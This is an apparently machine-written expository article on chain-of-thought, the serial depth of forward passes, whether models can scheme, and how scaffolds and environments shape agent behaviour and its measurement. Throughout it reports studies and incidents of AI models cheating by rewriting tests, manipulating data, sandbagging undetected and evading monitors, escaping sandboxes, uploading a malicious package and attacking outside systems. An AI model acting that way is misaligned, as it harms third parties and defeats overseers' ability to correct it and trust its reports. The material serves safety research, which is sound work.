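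The experiments with fresh starts cover two small models, one kind of problem and only four to eight attempts per measurement. They also match the number of tokens rather than the amount of computation. Within those limits, results often varied between attempts from the same text. In 148 cases, one to three of the first four attempts succeeded. After four more attempts, 55 of these cases had three to five successes out of eight, so in those 55 the same model working from the same text solved the problem about half the time.

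## What a run can work out that a single forward pass cannot

A forward pass sends its input through a fixed number of layers in sequence, however hard the question is. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers provide has to continue in a later pass, and the tokens written in between carry the intermediate results. With a chain of thought, a model can therefore work out answers that it could not reach in one pass.

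This limit is useful for safety because it pushes long reasoning into text that people can read. The evidence supports the conclusion that a plan requiring long reasoning will probably leave traces in the text, provided that the network stays shallow and the text means what it appears to mean. Even if no single pass can hold a plot, it doesn't follow that a model cannot plot against its developers.

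### Why long calculations go through tokens

Suppose one of five cups in a row hides a ball, and a text lists a long series of swaps. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap can track the ball through any number of swaps, because each pass only has to apply the next swap to the last position written.

A model that has to answer immediately needs another method. Its first few layers could work out how each pair of neighboring swaps rearranges the cups, handling all the pairs at once. The next layers could combine those results in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 swaps, this takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. But the rounds have to happen in sequence, and every doubling of the list adds another round, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

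When a model generates text, later passes can also read the internal vectors computed at earlier positions. This doesn't lengthen the chain of steps, because each layer reads only from the layer below it. Information from the top of the network can return to the bottom only through a token. A choice among 50,000 tokens conveys at most about 16 bits, while the vector used to make that choice usually has thousands of numbers.

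### What theorists have proved

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare circuits with transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. A circuit consists of simple gates, such as AND and OR, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The basic proof replaces each layer of a transformer with a small circuit and connects these circuits. A longer input doesn't add layers, so it doesn't make the combined circuit deeper.

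Without written steps, transformers can solve only the problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve, a class called TC⁰. Some gates in these circuits take a majority vote of their inputs. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the longest path from input to output may not grow.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that writing out steps extends what a transformer can compute by an amount that depends on the number of steps.

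| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within constant-depth threshold circuits |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known practical example |
| About n | Anything a finite automaton can do, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

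A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The cup puzzle needs five states, one for each position of the ball. For the stronger results, Merrill and Sabharwal have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the current tape position, the transformer looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

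These theorems depend on several assumptions. One is that the numbers inside the network can gain digits as the input grows, in proportion to log n. With a fixed number of digits, a transformer without written steps can't take a majority vote over inputs of every length. The proofs that written steps add power also assume a slightly altered way of normalizing the vectors and an idealized form of attention, which averages equally over the positions it selects and excludes the current one. The upper limits hold without these two changes. Nobody has proved that threshold circuits are weaker than polynomial-time computation, although most theorists believe it.

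The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length and the best possible weights. They don't show that a particular network will fail on 50 swaps, or that training will find weights that make good use of written steps. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding puzzle, for instance, the networks could represent a solution that ordinary training never found. In the theory, the decoder chooses each token by a fixed rule, so the results describe what one run can compute but not how sampled runs vary.

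### Counting the steps between tokens

For a real network, it helps to know how deep the "constant" depth is. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way of counting. They allow gates that combine two numbers, by addition or multiplication for example, and gates that apply a simple function to one number. The depth of a network that computes a function f is then

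Depth(f) = the smallest possible value, over all circuits that compute f, of the longest path from input to output

The analysis covers only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights in the network. Without this limit, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

Next, the person doing the count marks some points in the computation as interpretable. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between these points. In an ordinary language model, the interpretable points are the input and output tokens, so the opaque serial depth equals the depth of a single forward pass over the longest context, however many tokens the run contains.

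Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network that takes one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and returns one number:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs by weights at the same time (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and sets negative results to zero (1), which makes 4.
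- The output unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products in pairs (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening a layer adds little to the total, because even 1,000 products can be summed in pairs in only ten rounds.

For Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum context lengths, the same method gives upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. The formula for the smaller model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the context adds only eight steps. A better circuit design might need fewer steps, and training is not guaranteed to make use of the available depth.

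Other designs raise the count much more. In a recurrent network, information can also move sideways from one token position to the next, so the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. If nobody can interpret those vectors, every reasoning step adds the depth of a full pass. With 1,000 such steps, the small Gemma model's count would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. A memory that stores vectors between queries removes the limit, because the model can keep reading, processing and rewriting it.

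The score depends on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer tests for this but no formal definition. The safety organization Redwood Research has proposed a more definite but fairly permissive rule for comparing designs. Tokens count as interpretable if the model learned them from ordinary human media, such as text or code, and developers have not added new kinds of output or made the tokens encode something else. Redwood deliberately counts a chain of thought as interpretable even when later training has made it unreadable. A low score therefore guarantees that long reasoning passes through words, but people may be unable to follow them.

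By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and the depth of open models has grown little in recent years. Their approximate formula for a standard transformer is

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where the width is the number of entries in each internal vector and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it chooses a token, so two loops would bring this model to 10,320.

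Looping became a public controversy in September 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on its use in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) describes the number of loops as a dial that a developer under competitive pressure could easily turn up. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak". In the open model Nanbeige 4.2, two passes through the layers gave the best trade-off, and more passes slowed training for almost no gain. This result comes from one model, and another training method might make more loops worthwhile, but it is evidence against the assumption that extra depth automatically brings extra ability.

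### How much models do without writing it down

Depth limits what a pass can compute. Researchers measure what models can do in practice by stopping them from reasoning in text and testing how hard a question they can still answer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did this with mathematics problems in December 2025. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, June 2026) extended the approach to 43 benchmarks and 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions.

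Their main measure is a time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model gets right half the time. They fit a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the time people need, and read off where it crosses 50%. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could reason in text, found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends diverge after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

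As a check, Ward and colleagues also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to answer it correctly in eight attempts. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could handle questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens, and the figure doubled every 437 days. A stronger model may skip work that o3-mini had to write out, so a long chain of thought doesn't show that the model needed all of it.

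A model can make many forward passes without using chain of thought. Some of the benchmarks ask for a single token, but others ask for longer outputs or take several turns with tools. A model that writes a 200-token program makes 200 passes, and each can build on what is already written. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues added the longer tasks, so these don't seem to drive the trend. The three-minute figure is less certain. For many questions, another language model estimated the human times, and some questions test recall, which takes hardly any reasoning if the network has memorized the fact.

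A task that takes a person three minutes may also take a network fewer sequential steps, because the network can do a great deal in parallel and can recognize a type of problem that the person would have to work through. This would explain how the horizon could double every year while the depth of open models barely changed. If closed models have developed similarly, most of the progress came from better use of the same number of steps, and a developer could keep a network shallow while it still got better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

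Ward and colleagues extrapolated their trend to about 25 minutes by 2030. More recent tests suggest a faster rise, at least in mathematics. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by AISI, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model reached about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty. They can't be compared directly with Ward and colleagues' three minutes, because the problems and the human yardstick differ, but the jump within AISI's series is large. Astra's looped layers may have contributed, as may better training.

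OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to catch its misbehavior from its reasoning and actions. Astra is better at controlling what its chain of thought contains and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

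It is unclear how much of this is due to the architecture. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in reply to the reports about Astra that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. In an OpenAI study published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and, according to the Russian business magazine Инк, traced the loss of transparency to growing ability, architecture, training methods and the desire to save computation. A smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. In some of the tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so control alone is only an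 indirect sign of risk.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar overall judgment, reporting that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a tester instructs them to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without instructions.

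### Does a single pass look ahead?

A pass might do a few minutes' worth of human work without doing anything that resembles pursuing a goal. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a 2024 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, habryka and dxu considered whether a pass could do anything like that. According to dxu, a goal is useful to a system when the desired outcome is much easier to describe than all the acceptable ways of reaching it. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but in a more complicated world, a process that starts from the outcome and searches for actions that lead to it generally does better than such rules.

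habryka could imagine a model searching over the course of a whole reply, but had trouble seeing how it would do so within one pass. Most kinds of search repeat a procedure on their own results, and a standard forward pass has no loop. Moreover, nearly all of the training at the time rewarded the prediction of the next token, with very little feedback on complete replies.

dxu answered with AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. In one pass, its network returns only probabilities for the immediate next move. But training taught the network to imitate the results of an explicit search through later moves, so its internal computation probably looks further ahead than its output does. Human text likewise comes from people who plan, and a good predictor of it may have to model their planning. habryka replied that all of this would still have to fit into a single pass. For dxu this was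 less of a problem, because a brain can also do only so much in half a second, and people's general reasoning must come from repeating such short steps.

By that point habryka and dxu largely agreed that long planning happens in the sampling loop. They were still unsure how easily a model could redirect abilities it had learned for predicting the next token toward goals that span a whole reply. habryka guessed that this would be fairly easy but could not give a clear argument for it. dxu thought that if a little extra training makes a model dangerous, one should say that the model had the dangerous capability all along.

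Part of the disagreement concerns what training rewards. When a network learns to predict a late word in a text, it can use vectors computed at earlier positions, and training adjusts those earlier computations too. Next-token training therefore rewards a forward pass for preparing information that only later tokens need. It doesn't reward choosing a token for its later usefulness, because someone else has already written the training text. habryka's example is a model that repeats the important parts of a problem before they drop out of its context. A model that imitates people would rarely do this, but habryka suspected that reinforcement learning could teach it with perhaps a thousand examples. Developers have since trained models much more heavily on complete runs, so the claim that next-token prediction gets nearly all the training effort is weaker now than it was in 2024.

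There is direct evidence that a pass can prepare for words the model has yet to write. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, they found internal activity representing possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a different line that led up to that word. The activity at the line break thus influenced the intermediate words as well as the last one.

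This shows that a pass can compute information about tokens beyond the next one. It also agrees with the proof by Blondel and colleagues that next-token probabilities can reflect everything that might follow. Because later passes can read the vectors at the line break, a plan can persist over several tokens without appearing in the text. But this plan covered one line of verse, and its aim came from the form of the poem. The experiment shows look-ahead, which scheming would need, but gives little evidence about whether a pass can hold a lasting aim about the world outside the text.

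### From one pass to the whole model

In AI safety, scheming means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while covertly pursuing different ones. The argument that models can't scheme is that scheming takes more reasoning than one forward pass can do, and that a model's activity consists entirely of forward passes.

A run can do what none of its passes can, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If it did, a model that needs a page of working to solve a mathematics problem could never solve it. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems show that the difference may be large, since with enough written steps, a chain of shallow computations can do everything a computer can do in polynomial time.

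The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because serial depth limits what a pass can work out from its context but not how much work training put into the weights. AlphaZero's network can suggest a strong move in one pass because it was trained on the results of many earlier searches. Training could similarly leave a model with a habit of behaving well when a text looks like a test, and the model would not have to work out the reasons for that habit each time. The context may also contain a finished plan, so that the pass that begins a harmful command only has to carry out the next step.

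Some decisions involved in scheming are small. Ward and colleagues think that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction, whether a scenario looks like an evaluation, or which of several visible options to take. They doubt that three minutes is enough for complicated long-term plans to gain power, such as deciding to behave well during training for strategic reasons or to collude with other copies of the model, though twenty-five minutes would allow much more.

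If a scheme requires long reasoning about new circumstances, and the network has little opaque depth, then part of that reasoning has to pass through tokens. A monitor could catch it there, but only if the tokens are readable and the monitor checks the right place. In one of AISI's experiments, the monitor saw only the model's actions, and its results were mixed. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated sequences of actions.

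Visible reasoning can also fail to show which outcome it is biased toward. A consistent bias could work through many slight changes in wording, like the hidden hint in Macar and colleagues' experiments, and a monitor that searched for an explicit plan would find none.

If a run ends in a deceptive plan, the first pass didn't necessarily contain that plan or even make it likely. Resampling from an early point may show that most continuations end differently, and that the model arrived at the deception through something it happened to write along the way. To find a goal that was there from the beginning, researchers would have to look for it in the network's internal activity before the plan appears, as Lindsey and colleagues did for a planned rhyme.

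## How scaffolds and environments turn text into actions

A deceptive plan in a chain of thought or a command to delete a file has no effect outside the conversation until a scaffold, the software around the model, acts on it. Changing the scaffold can greatly change how often the same weights lead to harm. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) cut GPT-5's cheating on impossible programming tasks from 54% to 9% by giving the model a way to stop and call for a human. The weights still matter a great deal. When Anthropic put eight Claude models through the same simulated hacking exercise, the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12% to 82%, depending on the model.

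### The agent loop

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a system that moves from one state to the next. Before round r, its state is

Sᵣ = (G, Cᵣ, Mᵣ, Toolsᵣ, Eᵣ)

G is the user's goal, C the conversation so far, M the material the software has stored or looked up, and Tools the list of available tools. E is the environment, which includes databases, files, web pages and the clock. Each round has four steps:

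1. The scaffold builds a context from part of the state, and the model and decoder generate a text Yᵣ.
2. The scaffold parses the text into an action, Aᵣ = Parse(Yᵣ).
3. The environment returns an observation Oᵣ, which depends on the action and on Eᵣ.
4. The scaffold uses the text, the action and the observation to update the state to Sᵣ₊₁.

The token loop runs to completion inside the first step of every round.

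In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer disputes a refund and the model has to name a tool. At temperature 1, it gives a probability of 64% to looking up the order, 20% to passing the case to a human, 14% to asking the customer a question and 2% to denying the request. (The example treats each tool's name as one token, though real models usually split such names into several.)

When a scaffold executes a model's tool calls, sampling a different token can change the action, whereas in a chat it might only change the wording. Suppose two runs are identical up to the tool's name. In the first, the decoder samples "lookup_order". The scaffold queries the database and adds the record to the context. If the record shows that the parcel never arrived, the model can issue a refund in the next round. In the second, the decoder samples "escalate_case", and the customer waits for a human to take the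 case.

The chain rule also applies to these runs, but now half of the factors come from outside the model. If the scaffold follows fixed rules, then

P(Y₁, O₁, Y₂, O₂ …) = P(Y₁ | context₁) · P(O₁ | Y₁) · P(Y₂ | context₂) · P(O₂ | Y₁, O₁, Y₂) · …

The weights and decoding settings determine the probabilities of the texts Y, but the probabilities of the observations O depend on the environment. Suppose the model looks up the order in 64% of runs, and the order database fails to respond to one lookup in four. The model always issues the refund if the lookup succeeds and passes the case to a human if it fails. The customer then gets an immediate refund in 0.64 × 0.75 = 48% of runs. If a programmer makes the scaffold repeat failed lookups until they succeed, the figure rises to 64% with the same model and settings.

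### What the next-token function leaves open

The scaffold determines which contexts the model receives. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two tasks in which an agent analyzes experimental data, checks whether the results meet statistical thresholds and writes a report. The models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when told the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but the same models misbehaved in 4.5% when told it was for a grant renewal. With only one such pair of tasks, it is hard to tell whether the stated purpose or some other difference in wording caused the gap.

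Parsing rules determine which texts count as actions. One scaffold may reject a malformed command, while another repairs it or asks the model to try again. Retries can change the result substantially. If a model complies with a request in 10% of independent attempts, a scaffold that retries after each refusal, up to five attempts in total, gets compliance 41% of the time.

Other agents' messages also enter the context. In an experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), some agents saw an accepted cheat in the record of their first problem, while others started with an empty record. All then received a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of the first group cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate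 was 39%. The influence therefore lasted mainly when the scaffold kept the whole conversation.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found that one agent's admission of cheating can increase cheating in others, while one honest agent can reduce it. Messages had no effect on agents that had already decided what to do.

Fixing the random seed controls none of this. It reproduces the random numbers, but the resulting tokens also depend on the probabilities. In the refund example, the random number 0.70 gives "escalate_case", whose range runs from 0.64 to 0.84. If a revised refund policy in the context raises the probability of "lookup_order" to 0.75, the same number gives "lookup_order". An earlier reply that is one token longer also uses an extra random number, which shifts all the later draws. The seed therefore reproduces the token choices only if the contexts, tool results,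 other agents' messages and the server's rounding stay the same. Hydari and Iqbal suggest replaying a run by recording the tool results and feeding them back to the agent.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written task. A correct program then fails, so any pass means the model cheated, for example by rewriting the tests or writing code that recognizes them. They ran eight models in a minimal scaffold and in a full one with several tools, such as a text editor.

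On tasks from real software projects, the full scaffold increased both success on the original tasks and cheating on the impossible ones. On shorter puzzles, most models also cheated more with the full scaffold, sometimes while solving fewer of the original puzzles. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models cheat more in scaffolds with tools because developers mostly train them in such scaffolds. Extra attempts may also explain part of the increase on the puzzles, where the full scaffold allowed 25 turns instead of 10, but both scaffolds allowed 50 turns on the software projects.

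Some smaller changes had very large effects on GPT-5:

| Change | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | Software projects | 54% | 9% |

The stricter instructions already told the model to stop and report faulty tests, but the software kept returning failed attempts for another try. The last change let the model end the run by writing a specific phrase. This reduced cheating by OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

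Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero for a different reason. The models could no longer see what they had to get around, so the result is weak evidence about what they would do with access to the tests. They also solved fewer of the original tasks when the tests were hidden.

Scaffolds had smaller average effects on more conventional safety tests. Gringras (*Safety Under Scaffolding*, 2026) compared direct questions with three scaffolds on six models and scored 60,112 answers. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Scores with two of the scaffolds, one with simple tools and one with a critic that reviewed the answers, stayed within 2 percentage points of the scores for direct questions.

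The third scaffold, map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered them in separate calls to the model and combined the results. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, probably because splitting a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options, so the separate calls received a different kind of question. Changing the format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most tests, though the two formats also needed different scoring methods.

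The 7.3-point average combines changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Testing this scaffold on only one of these models would have misled a developer about the other.

Scaffolds affect success rates too. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffold, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software defect count as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by only 6 points. Opus 4.7 gained more from structured scaffolds on these questions than the two smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less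 on the scaffold. The simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, which may account for some of the gaps.

Public results show differences of similar size. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined a leaderboard for SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 15.6 points. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold had a median range of 5.4 points, so chance and small revisions probably explain only part of the gap.

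Results from small tests need more caution. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one setting that selects the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 retail customer-service tasks from 0.667 to 0.400. That is a difference of only four tasks, and the paper puts the noise from a single trial at 0.133, or two tasks.

### When the environment differs from its description

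In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the instructions incorrectly stated that the Claude models had no internet access. Four models gained access to real outside systems, in seven runs in total. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted the models' written statements that everything was simulated. For the September assessment, it tested those statements by rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered context.

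Mythos 5, which uploaded the malicious package to PyPI, had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly identified only 1% as such signs and had treated 72% as part of the simulation. With the same weights, the model therefore interpreted the same evidence very differently depending on the text before it.

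Anthropic added signs that the internet was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. The share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, just as it had without them. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped all uploads by the original route.

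The timing of instructions also mattered. A reminder of which systems were within the exercise stopped 90% of continuations when it came last in the context, but only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed it.

The scaffold also affected what the model said it believed. During long runs, the scaffold compacts the context, generally by replacing older text with a summary. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly before the first compaction, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in about 5 to 25% of its answers. Afterwards it almost never did, until a second compaction raised the figure to about 40%.

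Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. In reruns, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. The rate was almost the same, 67%, when it was given further proof that the company was real. When a notice in the system's output said that access was forbidden, the rate fell to 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly reading data. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

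In two of the incidents, the models had no working way to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task that had become impossible, but a configuration error made the command for doing so fail. It tried seven more times, and during the same run it broke into an outside system. The internal research model lost its assigned target when the test software shut down the target machine. When Anthropic reran it from around that point with a permitted way to end the task, the model gave up within four turns every time. This is consistent with the effect of the stopping option on GPT-5.

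These reruns are part of the evidence for Anthropic's verdict of biased reasoning and recklessness. The company found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercises. It calls the error that left the internet connection open the immediate cause and the models' behavior a second failure. This is the company's own assessment, and its analysis of the Opus 4.6 incident is only preliminary. The independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Its November report on AI research at Anthropic is separate from that work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

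A researcher with the weights and the transcript could calculate how likely Mythos 5 was to write a given command. But the researcher could not tell from the weights alone that the internet connection was open, who owned the machines on the other end, that 15 systems would install the package, or which commands a safeguard would block. The tests ran without the filter in Anthropic's coding product, which Anthropic estimates would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

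### Dispositions the model already has

One defense of claims about the model itself is that a scaffold only draws on dispositions the model already has. The next-token function covers every possible context, so a scaffold can select contexts but can't add new responses to them. On this view, the stopping option revealed that GPT-5 usually reports a broken task if it has a clear way to do so.

Anthropic's simulations support this view, because models with different weights behaved very differently in similar environments. In the hacking exercise, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of severely harmful runs and Mythos 5 the highest, while the newer Mythos 5.1 had a rate of 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, since an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehavior. In another simulation, none of the eight production models attacked an outside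 company's systems, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring did so in 38% of runs.

The scaffold also affects which problems a model solves. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds that all ran GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, but the five together solved 184, so the model could solve 37 problems that the best scaffold missed. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because repeated runs in a single scaffold also solve different problems. A good scaffold can be simple. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of problems with a scaffold of about 100 lines and 77.6% with a much larger one.

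A model can behave differently in two scaffolds even when its total score is the same. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

The reply is correct about text, but it makes "disposition" a very broad term. GPT-5 cheats on 54% of the impossible software tasks in one set-up and on 9% in another, so neither figure for its disposition to cheat means much without a description of the software around the model.

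The reply also accounts only for the model's contribution to the probability of a run. A scaffold that retries failed database lookups increases the number of refunds without any change in the model's dispositions. And if the test had been properly sealed, Mythos 5 could have written the same upload command, but no outside system would have installed the package.

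## Measuring how often a model behaves in a given way

When a behavior consists of a single token after a fixed context, one forward pass gives its exact probability. Cheating on a programming task or escaping from a sandbox takes many tokens, so evaluators have to generate many runs and count how many show the behavior. The resulting rate is an average over the situations they chose to test. If they generate 1,000 runs, they learn little about behaviors that occur much less often than once in 1,000 runs.

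### Reading a probability or counting runs

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it would accept being shut down and tells it to reply only "A" for yes or "B" for no. If the next-token distribution after the question gives "B" a probability of 0.03, then 3% of replies sampled at temperature 1 will start with "B". If the evaluator instead estimates this rate from 100 sampled replies, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 100), or 1.7 percentage points, which is more than half the rate.

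Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model testing, advises evaluators to read the probabilities when the model answers immediately and to sample repeatedly when it reasons first. Suppose a test has n independent questions, K sampled answers to each, and a probability p of the behavior that differs between questions. The variance of the average score is then

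variance = [ Var(p) + average of p(1 − p) / K ] / n

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the random draws. Using the model's exact probabilities instead of sampled answers removes the second term. If p is 0.9 on half of 100 questions and 0.1 on the other half, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points with one sampled answer per question, 4.1 with ten, and 4.0 with the exact probabilities. Reducing the error further requires more questions.

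When the model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of thought it might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) · P(answer | question, reasoning)

A forward pass at the end of one chain of thought gives only the probability of an answer given that chain. By then the chain has often largely determined the answer, so the probability is close to zero or one and is hardly more informative than the answer itself. The evaluator needs to sample many chains of thought to measure how often the model gives that answer.

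One pass can also score a long existing text, because the network computes a next-token distribution at every position at once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this method to study requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. For each request, they computed the probability of one harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled replies and counted those containing a keyword that suggested harmful instructions. This came closer to measuring the behavior they cared about but took far more compute.

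### When the first token misrepresents the answer

Many tests of chat models have used multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities that the reply's first token would be each answer letter. This works only if the model begins its reply with an answer letter.

Even exact first-token probabilities can differ from how often a model gives each answer. Suppose a model starts its reply with "The" with probability 0.95, "B" with 0.03 and "A" with 0.02. An evaluator who looks only at the letters would conclude that the model prefers B by 60% to 40%. But suppose every reply that starts with "The" continues "The answer is", followed by A with probability 0.8 or B with 0.2. The model then answers A with probability 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.8, or 78%.

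*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the written answers of instruction-tuned models and found that the scores heavily misrepresented what the models wrote. The scores also depended more on the format of the prompt and were more biased toward particular answer options than the written answers were. The paper warns especially about sensitive questions, which models often refuse to answer. If a model nearly always opens its reply with an apology, comparing the scores of the answer letters measures a preference that the model almost never expresses.

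Later the same year, *Look at the Text* (2024) varied the questions in many ways and found that written answers were more robust than first-token answers. The two were about equally robust in a Mistral model, the only tested model whose first tokens matched its text. The mismatch therefore seems to make first-token answers less robust, and evaluators can check for it by sampling some replies before they rely on first-token answers.

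Both papers are from early 2024, and the size of the mismatch in the models they tested can't be used to estimate it in current ones. The first token is even less informative in models that reason before they answer, because it usually begins the reasoning.

### Scoring answers that somebody else wrote

Other tests give a model two finished answers to a prompt and check which one it favors. These evaluations are off-policy because they use text from a fixed collection, whereas an on-policy evaluation uses text that the model generates itself. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that the two measure different things. A principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't settle every case, so a model given an ambiguous request might ask a question, refuse, answer tentatively or offer a limited alternative. A test with two stored answers can't show how often the model does each of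 these, or how its first reply would affect the rest of a conversation.

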